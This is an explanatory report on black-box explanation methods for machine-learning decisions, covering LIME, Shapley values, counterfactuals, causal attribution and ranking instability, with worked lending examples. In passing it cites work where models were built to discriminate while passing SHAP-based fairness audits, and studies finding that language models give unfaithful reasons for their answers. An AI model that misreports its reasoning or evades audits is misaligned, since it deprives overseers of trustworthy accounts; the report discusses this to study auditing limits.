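# Black-box explanations of model decisions: their limits and the risk of naming the wrong cause

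## What black-box explanations are and what it means for a feature to cause a decision

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to past data. It takes in a case described by features, such as an applicant's income and debts, and returns an output, such as a credit score or a diagnosis. Banks, hospitals and public bodies use such models to make or inform decisions about people, who often want to know the reasons. They can seldom find out by inspecting the model, because it may combine thousands of features in ways that nobody can follow, and its owner may keep it secret.

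Black-box explanation methods are meant to avoid both obstacles. They send inputs to the model, record the outputs, and use these records to explain the decision. The result is called a post hoc explanation because a separate procedure produces it after the model has made its decision. Researchers disagree about how often these explanations name the features that caused the output. The disagreement matters because someone who relies on a wrong explanation may misjudge whether a model is biased.

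### Levels of access

How much an outsider can learn about a model depends on what access its owner allows. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access into levels, borrowing most of their terms from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model inputs of their choice and see its outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect and change the model's internals, including the weights (the numbers set during training), the activations (the intermediate values the model computes for a given input) and the gradients (the rates at which the output changes as an input or a weight changes). Grey-box access gives any partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities from which a language model draws its next word. An owner can also let auditors run any procedure they like on the internals without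 letting them copy the weights, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access.

Outside-the-box access gives the auditor information about how people built the system and how they use it, such as training data, code and documentation. It can accompany any of the other levels of access. A journalist with an ordinary account on a commercial chatbot has black-box access. A researcher who downloads a model's weights has white-box access, but may know nothing about the data used to train it. Casper and colleagues found that, as of January 2024, the publicly known external audits of leading AI systems had been black-box, supplemented by a little documentation.

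A small example shows what black-box access offers. Suppose a lender's model uses two features, yearly income and debt, both in thousands of dollars, and computes

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{income} - 3 \times \text{debt}.$$

The lender approves every application that scores 50 or more. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 12 scores 44, so the lender turns her down. An outsider with black-box access can't see the formula, but can enter any income and debt and see the resulting score and decision.

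### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is one of the two best-known explanation methods. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier. It relies on the fact that a complicated function can look simple near one point, much as a short piece of a curve looks almost straight. For a text or an image, the method works as follows.

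1. Describe the input as a list of parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of an email or the patches of a picture. Each part is either present (1) or absent (0).
2. Make many altered copies of the input by removing random selections of parts.
3. Send every copy to the model and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks as the copy gets less like the original.
5. Fit a simple linear model to the recorded outputs. It assigns one number to each part and adds up the numbers of the parts that are present.

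In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model $g$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ is that copy written as a row of ones and zeros. The model's output is $f(z)$, and $g(z')$ is a linear approximation of it. $D$ measures how far the copy is from the original, and the analyst sets the width $\sigma$, which determines how far away a copy can be and still count. The analyst also limits how many features can receive a non-zero number, so that a person can take in the result. That result is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number that is supposed to express its share in the decision.

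Ribeiro and colleagues described a case in which this worked well. They examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist ones and labeled 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME gave high weights to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either belief. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had picked up a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection with the task. The analysts found it using only queries to the classifier.

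The same paper states two limits. First, a list of present and absent patches cannot express some behaviour. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", for example, no single patch is responsible. Second, where the model bends sharply even close to the input, a straight line may not fit it, although the analyst can measure and report how bad the fit is. The lender's model is itself a straight line, so a version of LIME that nudges income and debt up and down would return the coefficients in its formula, 2 for income and −3 for debt. For a model that curves, the coefficients depend on the width the analyst chose.

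### Shapley values and counterfactual explanations

The other well-known method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 a way to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned it into a general tool for explaining models, which they named SHAP. The features take the place of the players. The payoff is the gap between the model's output for this input and its average output. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

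$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

$F$ is the set of all features, and $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$. The term $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the values of the features in $S$ are known. The square bracket is the change in that output from adding feature $i$ to the group. This change can depend on which features are already there, so the formula is a weighted average over every possible group. The fraction in front is the weight, which equals the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when features are added one at a time in random order.

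Suppose that applicants have an average income of 50 and an average debt of 12, so the average score is 64. If we reveal the refused applicant's income first, the expected score falls from 64 to 44, and revealing her debt leaves it at 44. If we reveal her debt first, the expected score stays at 64 because her debt equals the average, and revealing her income then lowers it to 44. Income contributes −20 and debt contributes 0 in both orders, so these are their Shapley values. They add up to −20, the difference between her score and the average. Lundberg and Lee give a general rule for linear models, in which a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between the person's value and the average value.

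With twenty features there are more than a million groups, so software usually works from a sample of them. It must also choose values for the features outside $S$, and that choice changes the scores when features are correlated. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once that choice is fixed, Shapley values are the only method that explains an output as a sum of feature scores and meets three conditions. The scores must add up to the output. A feature that is absent from the input must get zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall. These conditions set a standard for dividing credit fairly, but the person asking for an explanation may have wanted something else.

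A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision, instead of giving scores. The refused applicant might hear that she would have got the loan with an income of 43,000 dollars, or that she would have got it with a debt of 10,000 dollars.

### Three meanings of "why did the model decide this?"

People bring habits from ordinary life to such explanations, so they can easily mistake a short list of scored features for a list of causes. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. He reports that people mostly ask why one thing happened instead of another, settle on one or two causes out of many, and find statistical relationships less satisfying than causes. Professionals also want causes. *Explaining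 the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) quotes a chief scientist in industry who said that "figuring out causal factors is the holy grail of explainability".

That same paper adopts the philosopher James Woodward's definition of causal explanation, in which X helps to explain Y if some intervention on X would change Y under suitable background conditions. The user must still specify X and Y. For a model's decision, X can be the number that someone typed into the model or the fact about a person that the number records. One can also ask how much X matters, not just whether it matters. So "why did the model decide this?" can mean at least three different questions, and different evidence is relevant to each.

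Anyone with black-box access can find out what a model would have output if one input had been different. They do this with an input intervention, which means changing one feature, holding the rest fixed and recording the output. Entering an income of 43 and a debt of 12 into the lender's model, for example, gives a score of exactly 50. This is an unusually clean experiment. In a file of past loan decisions, people with low incomes may also have high debts, so a pattern in the file could come from either. An auditor who chooses the inputs can change income while holding debt fixed, which separates their effects.

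Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make the point formally by distinguishing a person's true features from the algorithm's inputs. The two normally match, but an experimenter can set the inputs to other values. The only causal knowledge the experimenter needs to work out the result is that the inputs cause the output, so it doesn't matter how income and debt affect each other in the world.

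The answer is exact for the inputs tried, provided the model always gives the same output for the same input; a model with random outputs needs repeated queries. The answer may not hold for other inputs. The lender might apply a different rule to debts above 100, and an auditor who never enters such a debt will not see it. Casper and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a black box behaves in general. Changing one feature at a time can also miss the effect of changing several together. If the lender required an income of at least 45 and a debt of at most 10, the applicant would still be rejected after meeting either requirement alone, and only a query that changed both features would show that approval was possible.

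**How important is a feature overall?** To answer this, the auditor has to reduce many possible interventions to one number per feature. The table applies four of the ways to do this to the refused applicant. The third row compares her with first-time borrowers, whose average income in this example is 42 and whose average debt is 6.

| Summary | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Change in score for each extra 1,000 dollars | +2 | −3 |
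| Shapley value, compared with all applicants | −20 | 0 |
| Shapley value, compared with first-time borrowers | −4 | −18 |
| Smallest single change that wins the loan | 3,000 more | 2,000 less |

Every entry is correct. The second row gives debt no part in the refusal, while the fourth shows that a smaller change in debt than in income would lead to approval. Janzing and colleagues would rightly defend the zero, because a value equal to the average contributes nothing to a deviation from the average. But an applicant who reads the zero as "my debt did not matter" would be mistaken. Averaging over many people adds another choice. If incomes vary widely among applicants and debts hardly at all, income accounts for most of the spread in scores, even though a thousand of debt affects the score more than a thousand of income.

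Querying the model more does not remove this dependence, because the model in the example is fully known and the rows still differ. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of 105 works that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they ask researchers to publish the comparison point along with the scores. They also report a study by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the features in the same order.

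**Did the real-world attribute behind the feature cause the outcome for the person?** Suppose the applicant's income dropped from 50 to 40 last year because she fell ill. If she had stayed well, she would have scored 64 and got the loan, so in the everyday sense her illness caused the refusal. The model has no input for illness, so queries can show only that an income of 40 instead of 50 leads to a refusal at her level of debt. Showing that her illness lowered her income requires evidence about her life.

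Advice has the same problem. To earn the missing 3,000 dollars, the applicant might take a job further away and borrow 4,000 for a car to reach it. She would then reapply with an income of 43 and a debt of 16, score 38 and fail again. The query was accurate that the model would pass her at an income of 43 if her debt stayed the same, but the car loan would have raised her debt. The problem is more serious with proxies, which are features that carry information about another feature. A postcode, for example, can carry information about race. A query that changes the postcode measures how the model uses postcodes, but it cannot show why people of different races live where they do.

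Two recent papers build methods for questions about what happens in the world, such as whether a borrower repays, and distinguish these methods from LIME and SHAP, older attribution methods that concern what the model outputs. *CAS* (2026) contrasts the quantity that LIME and SHAP break down, a prediction minus a reference prediction, with the difference between the outcomes a person would have under two different interventions. A feature can predict an outcome well because it is a proxy for something else or a consequence of it, and changing the feature would then not change the outcome. Conversely, an intervention with a real effect may get little predictive importance. *FADO* (2026) illustrates this difference with five small causal models, calling a feature predictive if its Shapley-based score is high and causal if manipulating it would change the outcome.

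Answers of this kind depend on assumptions. The method in *CAS* assumes, among other things, that people who received an intervention and people who did not are comparable after adjusting for their recorded characteristics. Querying a model cannot test whether they are comparable in this way.

Researchers therefore seem to contradict one another about whether attribution scores are causal, but much of the conflict arises because they have different effects in mind. Sarpong and Commey hold that most methods compute associations, which become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. Others, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on explainable AI and causality, read attributions as estimates of causal effects for a single case. Janzing and colleagues defend, on explicitly causal grounds, a version of the Shapley value that averages the results of real interventions on the model's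 inputs. This version needs further assumptions only when someone reads it as a statement about people. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) lists confusing these two readings among the errors that explanations invite: a method correctly identifies what causes the model's output, and people then mistake the result for a cause in the world.

### The claim that black-box explanations miss causes

The best-known argument against black-box explanations comes from Casper and colleagues, who presented their paper at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in June 2024. In a list of the limits of black-box access, they write that many black-box techniques for counterfactual explanations mislead because they "fail to reliably identify causal relationships" between a system's input features and its outputs. They later write that attribution methods that change inputs and observe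 the output also frequently mislead and can fail in the same way. The words "many" and "can" allow for methods that succeed, and "reliably" allows for methods that succeed some of the time.

Their position paper argues that auditors need more than black-box access. It surveys other people's work and reports no experiments of its own on explanations. Several of the works it cites nearby concern other failures. It cites an essay by Cynthia Rudin and a paper by Hamon and colleagues to support the general statement that explaining decisions from outside is difficult. Papers by Aïvodji and colleagues and by Slack and colleagues concern adversaries who exploit explanation methods to make harmful decisions look acceptable. Turpin and colleagues studied language models that give reasons for their own answers and found that the reasons were often unfaithful, meaning that they did not report what drove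 the answer.

Casper and colleagues cite the same single source both times for the causal claim itself. That source, *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* by Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021), is a systematic review of algorithms that produce counterfactual explanations for any model. Chou and colleagues checked whether each algorithm rests on a formal theory of causation, in particular Judea Pearl's structural causal models, sets of equations that describe how each quantity depends on its causes. Among the 25 algorithms they compared, they found only one attempt to do this, a method by Karimi and colleagues for recommending actions to people. They conclude that most of the others produce spurious correlations instead of causes and effects.

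The review bases that conclusion on how the algorithms are built. It did not measure how often they name the wrong cause on models where the cause is known. The algorithms also lack a structural causal model, which would describe how a person's debt responds when her income changes, but this matters mainly for questions about the world. An algorithm without such a model can still report correctly that an income of 43,000 dollars would have reversed the lender's decision, and a single query confirms it. Chou and colleagues therefore give good grounds to distrust counterfactual explanations as advice about what to change in one's life, but weaker grounds for the claim as Casper and colleagues word it, which concerns a system's inputs and outputs. Testing that claim requires models whose dependence on each input is already known, so that one can check an explanation against it.

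## How correlated inputs give credit to features the model does not use

A model that uses only one of its two inputs is a good first test of an explanation method. If the explanation is meant to identify the causes of the output, the unused input should get no credit. One common kind of Shapley value fails this test when the two inputs are correlated, because of how it handles omitted features.

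### What stands in for a missing feature

The Shapley formula measures how a model's expected output changes when one more feature becomes known. But a model can't run on part of an input. The lender's model from the previous section requires a number for debt even when the analyst is calculating the expected output from income alone, so the analyst has to decide where that number comes from.

The **conditional** version averages the model's output over the cases that share the known values. For an applicant with an income of 40, it uses the debts of people who earn 40. The **marginal** version uses everyone's debts, whatever they earn. It pairs each debt in the file with an income of 40 and averages the resulting scores. In symbols,

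$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the remaining features, which vary from case to case. The vertical bar means that the average includes only cases with those known values.

The two versions give the same Shapley values if income and debt are independent, because people who earn 40 then have the same spread of debts as everyone else. If income and debt are correlated, the values generally differ. Sarpong and Commey write that the choice between the two versions is often the most consequential one in a Shapley attribution.

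A score labeled SHAP may be either the conditional or the marginal version. Lundberg and Lee defined their scores with the conditional version but estimated them with the marginal one, which is easier to compute, by assuming that features are independent. TreeSHAP, a fast method for models built from decision trees, originally estimated the conditional version. Its recent releases use the marginal version by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). Software and papers often call the marginal version "interventional".

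### One coin recorded twice

Janzing and colleagues show the difference with a model that returns its first input, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. The two inputs are always equal, so only (0,0) and (1,1) occur, each half the time. For (1,1), the model returns 1. Its average output is 0.5, so an explanation of this output has the remaining 0.5 to divide between the two features.

| Known features | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, marginal |
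|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Only $x_2 = 1$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. If the second record shows heads, the first must too, so the conditional version gives an expected output of 1. The marginal version sets $x_2$ to 1 but leaves $x_1$ as a fair coin, so its expected output is still 0.5.

The Shapley value of a feature averages its contribution when it comes first and when it comes second. The conditional version gives

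$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[(1-0.5)+(1-1)\bigr] = 0.25, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl[(1-0.5)+(1-1)\bigr] = 0.25,$$

and the marginal version gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[(1-0.5)+(1-0.5)\bigr] = 0.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl[(0.5-0.5)+(1-1)\bigr] = 0.$$

So the conditional version gives half the credit to $x_2$, which the model does not use. This is consistent with the Shapley rule that a player who adds nothing gets nothing, because the rule applies to the expected outputs in the table, and under the conditional version $x_2$ raises the expected output when it comes first. Janzing and colleagues conclude that a non-zero conditional score does not show that the model depends on the feature.

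The problem doesn't require perfect correlation. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out the conditional scores for a linear model with two features, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. If the model is $\beta x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, and the features have correlation $\rho$, the scores are

$$\phi_1 = \beta x_1 - \tfrac{\rho}{2}\beta x_2, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{\rho}{2}\beta x_2.$$

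Suppose $\beta = 10$ and $\rho = 0.8$, and a person has an average $x_1$ but an $x_2$ two standard deviations above average. The model's output for this person is exactly average, so there is no difference from the average to explain. The conditional version still gives $x_2$, which the model does not use, a score of 8, and gives $x_1$, which it does use, a score of −8. This happens because the high $x_2$ raises the expected value of $x_1$, and with it the expected output, and the negative score for $x_1$ cancels that increase.

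A feature the model does not use can even get the most credit. In *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, Ma and Tourani (2020) construct a quantity T that is the sum of three independent causes plus noise. A fourth feature, S, is the same sum with separate noise and has no effect on T. A linear model of the three causes explains 75% of the variation in T, and adding S does not improve it, so the best linear model with all four features gives S no weight. Ma and Tourani then refit the model on every subset of the features and use the Shapley formula to divide the 75% among them. S gets 25.5 percentage points, while each of the three causes gets 16.5. S scores well because it is the best substitute when the causes are missing. It explains 56% of the variation by itself, compared with 25% for any one cause.

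### The argument for the marginal version

Janzing and colleagues argue that only the marginal version reports causes of the output. Their argument rests on the difference between seeing a value and setting it. Seeing that an applicant earns 40 may change what we expect her debt to be. Typing 40 into the income field leaves the debt field as it was. They write the second operation with Judea Pearl's symbol "do" and show that

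$$E\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where $Y$ is the model's output. The right-hand side is the marginal version. An intervention on some inputs cuts their link with the others but keeps any correlations among the others, so the analyst should draw the remaining values together from real cases and ignore the values of the changed inputs. On this view the shortcut in SHAP was correct all along. Janzing and colleagues warn that researchers who "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional average more accurately are making it worse.

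If changing a feature never changes the model's output, the feature's marginal score is zero for every case. A non-zero marginal score, computed exactly, therefore proves that the model responds to the feature for at least some inputs. A score of zero does not prove that the model ignores the feature, because the refused applicant's debt scored zero for being average even though the lender's model uses debt.

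Rozenfeld points out that, with two features, the conditional version's scores are the average of the scores under two causal assumptions, that the first feature causes the second and that the second causes the first. For the coins, the first assumption gives all 0.5 to $x_1$ and the second gives all 0.5 to $x_2$, so the average is 0.25 each. If a hidden common cause makes the features agree, both assumptions are false. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional version treats correlation as causation and that nobody should use it for correlated features. This follows if the scores are meant to identify causes, but some auditors want to know something else, as discussed below.

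### Queries on cases that never occur

The marginal version's guarantee can require querying the model on inputs that never occur. In the coin example, finding the expected output when only $x_2$ is known means querying the model at (0,1), a combination that never occurs. This is the main objection to marginal scores in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020), which describes a model trained on two features and their product. If a query changes the product's value while holding the two features fixed, the new value will almost certainly not equal their product. Rozenfeld gives the example of a person under 16 who holds a driving licence. A model has learned little or nothing about such cases in training, but its outputs for them still affect the explanation.

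The effect can be large. Each model below returns 0 for (0,0) and 1 for (1,1), so no real case can tell them apart.

| Model | Marginal scores for (1,1) | Conditional scores for (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| $x_1 \times x_2$ | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| $5x_2 - 4x_1$ | −2 and 2.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The marginal scores describe the three formulas correctly. The last model responds strongly to each input, in opposite directions, but nobody who receives a decision from it will ever see that response. Kumar and colleagues also cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but not on the unrealistic ones SHAP uses, so the explanations look fair.

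Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22, because the conditional version has problems too. With $d$ features, the analyst must estimate up to $2^d$ different distributions from data that may be sparse. The scores also depend on which redundant features the analyst lists. If only $x_1$ is listed, it gets the full 0.5. Adding a duplicate record cuts this to 0.25, and adding a third record cuts it to about 0.17, although the model and its outputs stay the same. Kumar and colleagues note that if a sensitive feature has a perfect non-sensitive duplicate, two fairness audits of the same function can report different amounts of influence, depending on whether they count the duplicate.

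They conclude that intervening on some features of a real case is "inherently misleading". Rozenfeld replies that the marginal version's difficulties are practical, that they come from sparse data and poor extrapolation, and that analysts can often reduce them. For an auditor, much depends on whether the feature can realistically change while the others stay the same. Income and debt are correlated, but many people with the same income have different debts. An auditor can query the model on such cases one by one and check whether the response that produced a marginal score also appears there. Where two features never differ in reality, like the coins, only an unrealistic query can show which one the model uses. Which one it uses doesn't affect any present decision, but it would matter if the features later began to differ.

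### When credit for an unused feature is useful

In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) had a reason to give credit to features the model does not use, which Janzing and colleagues reject. Their example is redlining, in which lenders left race out of their decisions but used the applicant's postcode, which is strongly linked to race in a segregated city. An auditor who changes only the race field will find no effect, and would miss the proxy by stopping there. Adler and colleagues say that race has an indirect influence in such a case, and they designed a way to measure it without retraining the model.

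Adler and colleagues measure a feature's influence by removing it from the data, along with its traces in the other features, and checking how much worse the model does. Suppose an auditor wants to remove sex, and income is one of the model's inputs. The auditor ranks people by income within each sex. Someone at the 70th percentile for her sex then receives a new income, the median of the incomes at the 70th percentile of each group. Men and women now have the same distribution of incomes, so income no longer reveals sex, and everyone keeps their rank within their group. The auditor does the same for each of the other features, runs the model on the altered data, and takes the fall in accuracy as the influence of sex. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a combination of features may still reveal sex, because the method treats features one at a time.

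Adler and colleagues tested their method on 6,000 artificial items in two classes. Feature A was the item's row number, B was twice that number, and C was its negative. They trained a decision tree that used only A and classified every item correctly. An earlier method, by Henelius and colleagues, measures direct influence by shuffling features at random. Shuffling A reduced accuracy to 50%, while shuffling B or C left it at 100%. With the method of Adler and colleagues, accuracy fell to 50% for A and to 53% for B and C. As in the coin example, B and C received credit although the model did not use them. Here the researchers could read the model, and they regard that credit as a success.

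Adler and colleagues found a similar pattern in census data on 48,842 Americans, where a decision tree predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The direct method found no influence for sex or race. When they removed the traces of sex, 13% of the tree's predictions changed, and removing those of race changed 8%.

These figures show how much the tree relies on information that also reveals a person's sex or race, but not why. Working hours, for example, may differ between men and women and may also predict income for reasons unrelated to sex. The method counts both kinds of information together, so its result flags a possible proxy for someone to investigate.

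Kumar and colleagues observe that conditional Shapley values follow the same principle, because they credit a feature for what it reveals about the others. The unused coin's score of 0.25 correctly reflects the fact that someone who knows $x_2$ can predict the output. Rozenfeld describes a compromise proposed by Chen and colleagues, in which researchers use marginal values to explain the model and conditional values to explore relationships in the data. This seems right, provided that nobody presents a conditional score as something the model did.

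### Shapley values that use a causal graph

Redlining has a causal side that neither version captures. If a person's race affects where she can live, and her postcode affects the decision, then race has a real effect on the outcome through the postcode. The marginal version gives race zero, and the conditional version would credit it for any correlation, whatever produced it. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose a third way to fill in missing features. They imagine setting the known features to their values in the world, and let the other features respond as their causes dictate:

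$$v_{\text{causal}}(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr].$$

The formula uses the same "do" as Janzing and colleagues, but applies it to facts about the person instead of the numbers in the input fields. Changing one fact can then change others. To find out which, the analyst needs a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects. In the coin example, the scores depend on how the coins came to agree, even when the data and the model $f = x_1$ stay the same.

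| Why the coins agree | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ determines $x_2$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| A hidden factor determines both | 0.5 | 0 |
| $x_2$ determines $x_1$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the credit given to the unused feature $x_2$ is justified, because setting $x_2$ to heads would make $x_1$ come up heads and so change the output. Heskes and colleagues split each score into a direct and an indirect effect, and all of the 0.25 for $x_2$ is indirect. An earlier proposal by Frye and colleagues counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. Here it would give all 0.5 to $x_2$ and nothing to $x_1$, the only feature the model uses. Heskes and colleagues say that either method may be suitable, depending on whether people want to credit the root cause or spread the credit along the causal chain.

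One test compared marginal and causal scores for a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. Two days in 2012, October 10 and December 3, had almost the same temperature, about 13 degrees Celsius, and similar predictions of 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal scores were nearly the same for both days and gave most of the credit to temperature. The causal scores also gave credit to the season, so they differed between the cool October day and the mild December one.

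To get these scores, Heskes and colleagues had to assume that the season affects the weather and not the reverse. In general, their method needs at least a partial causal order of the features. For features that the order leaves tied, it also needs a judgment about whether they are correlated because they affect each other or because something else affects them both. The order is hard to dispute in the rental example, but it would be much harder to agree on for income, education and place of residence. Queries to the model can't settle such disputes, because the first and last rows of the table describe the same model.

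### Separating causes of a prediction from features that merely go with it

The methods described so far assume that a model's inputs are features that people understand. But an image classifier takes in pixels, and a list of pixels is not a useful explanation. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Numair Sani and two colleagues describe a way to test features that a person would name, such as the shape of a bird's wing. They also try to learn the causal graph from data, so that the analyst doesn't have to supply it.

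The method needs a set of images labeled for the features of interest and the model's prediction for each image. The analyst gives both to an existing algorithm, FCI (Fast Causal Inference). FCI starts with a graph that links every variable to every other, then deletes the link between two variables if they are statistically independent when some group of the other variables is held fixed. It uses the pattern of remaining links to work out which directions of causation are possible. The analyst also specifies that a prediction cannot cause the contents of the image. Each feature is then assigned one of four relations with the prediction.

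| Link in the graph | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Feature → prediction | The feature is a cause of the prediction |
| Feature ↔ prediction | An unmeasured common cause links them |
| Feature ○→ prediction | The feature is a cause, or an unmeasured common cause links them, or both |
| No link | They are independent once certain other features are held fixed |

Sani and colleagues simulated 5,000 images containing bars, circles and rectangles. Vertical bars and circles made a positive label more likely. Rectangles had no effect on the label, but they were correlated with it because they appeared more often in images with circles. The researchers trained a neural network on the pixels to 81% accuracy, then left circles out of the list of features to mimic an analyst who had overlooked them. The causal discovery algorithm FCI marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the network's predictions. It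 linked rectangles to the predictions only through an unmeasured common cause, which correctly suggested that the list was missing something.

The simulation fixes what caused the labels, but the method is supposed to find what caused the network's predictions. Sani and colleagues infer from the network's accuracy that the two probably match. They did not draw rectangles into images to see whether the predictions changed, and they leave such tests to future work. Their two experiments with real images gave plausible results, but there is no known answer to check them against. For a network that sorted birds into nine groups, the most stable causes were wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape. For one that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays, they were three findings that doctors associate with the disease.

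The method also depends on several assumptions:

- Each variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect once its direct causes are fixed.
- Every independence in the data reflects a missing causal link and not two effects that happen to cancel out.
- No variable causes itself through a loop.
- No labeled feature completely determines another, which rules out the two coins.

Even when these assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only to very large samples, and the data may leave many links undecided. But the method needs only a record of predictions, so an auditor can use it when a company won't allow queries to the model. If the company does allow queries and the auditor can edit the feature realistically, changing the feature and observing the prediction is a more direct test that needs fewer assumptions.

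### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Correlated features cause another problem when a developer trains the same kind of model again. If two features carry the same information, a model can rely on either, and chance may decide which. A model that returns $x_1$ and one that returns $x_2$ fit the coin data equally well, so a developer may get the first model from one training run and the second from the next. The marginal scores will then swap.

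Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this observation into a theorem about rankings of features by overall importance. They define three properties.

- A ranking is **faithful** to a model if it places feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever $j$ has the higher attribution score in that model.
- It is **stable** if it is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
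- It is **complete** if it places one feature above the other in every pair, without ties.

"Faithful" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this subject. A faithful explanation only has to agree with a model's scores, even if those scores don't identify what drove the output. A conditional ranking can therefore be faithful and still credit a feature the model does not use.

Under the theorem, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if the training procedure can produce two models that score a pair of correlated features in opposite orders. Suppose one model scores $j$ above $k$ and another scores $k$ above $j$. A complete ranking must put one feature first, say $j$. A stable ranking must then put $j$ first for the second model too, but a faithful ranking must put $k$ first for that model because it scores $k$ higher, which is a contradiction. The same argument works if the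 ranking puts $k$ first. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof in Lean, a proof checker.

The proof is short because it assumes that two models exist that rank the features in opposite orders. Correlation alone doesn't guarantee this. Caraker and colleagues argue that such models will exist when the features are interchangeable for the task, training involves chance, and the algorithm has no built-in preference between the features. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that always returns the same model. It also may not apply when the features differ enough in their real effect on the outcome, because every model may then rank them in the same order.

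It is less clear how large the difference in effects must be. In one of their experiments, with a correlation of 0.5, rankings flipped in half of the comparisons when two features had equal effects and never when the effects differed by 0.2. With a correlation of 0.9 and the same difference, one table shows flips in 48% of comparisons and another shows none. They also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, so the problem is common.

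Giving up any one of the properties removes the contradiction, and each choice suits a different purpose.

An analyst who gives up stability ranks features by the scores of one particular model. People ordinarily use SHAP this way, and it keeps the detail about the model that made the decision. However, separate training runs will disagree half the time about which of two interchangeable features ranks higher. Caraker and colleagues give the example of a lender that must tell rejected applicants the main reason. Depending on the random seed, the lender might cite income or the ratio of debt to income.

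If the analyst gives up faithfulness, they fix one order of features for all models. Every notice then gives the same reason and no features tie, but for interchangeable features the order contradicts the scores of half the models.

An analyst who gives up completeness can rank features as tied. Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models, averaging their scores and reporting features as tied when the averages don't clearly differ. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, the order of correlated features flipped 18.7% of the time for single models and 3.7% of the time for averages over 25 models. With this method, the lender could report that income and the debt ratio were jointly the main factors.

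Switching to conditional scores doesn't avoid the theorem in general. Caraker and colleagues prove that the theorem still applies to two correlated features with equal effects and matching places in the causal graph, as long as their conditional scores differ for some model. The two coins don't meet that last condition, because each coin scores 0.25 whichever one the model reads. Their ranking is stable only because they always tie.

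Caraker and colleagues conclude that an audit for proxies based on one model's SHAP scores is a coin flip when the proxy and a legitimate feature are correlated and about equally important. This is true if the audit is meant to show what models of this type tend to use, but it doesn't follow for the particular model a lender has deployed. If one training run produces a model that uses postcodes and another produces one that uses incomes, the models differ, and an auditor who reports different features for them has made no error. Averaging the scores over retrained models would hide this difference. It also requires the training data and code, which an auditor with only black-box access doesn't have.

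## Proofs that attribution scores can rank the wrong feature first

When inputs are correlated, an explanation can assign importance to a feature that the model does not use, as with the coin recorded twice. Independent inputs avoid that problem, but the feature with the largest score may still have had no part in the decision. A score may also contain no information about what would happen if the feature changed.

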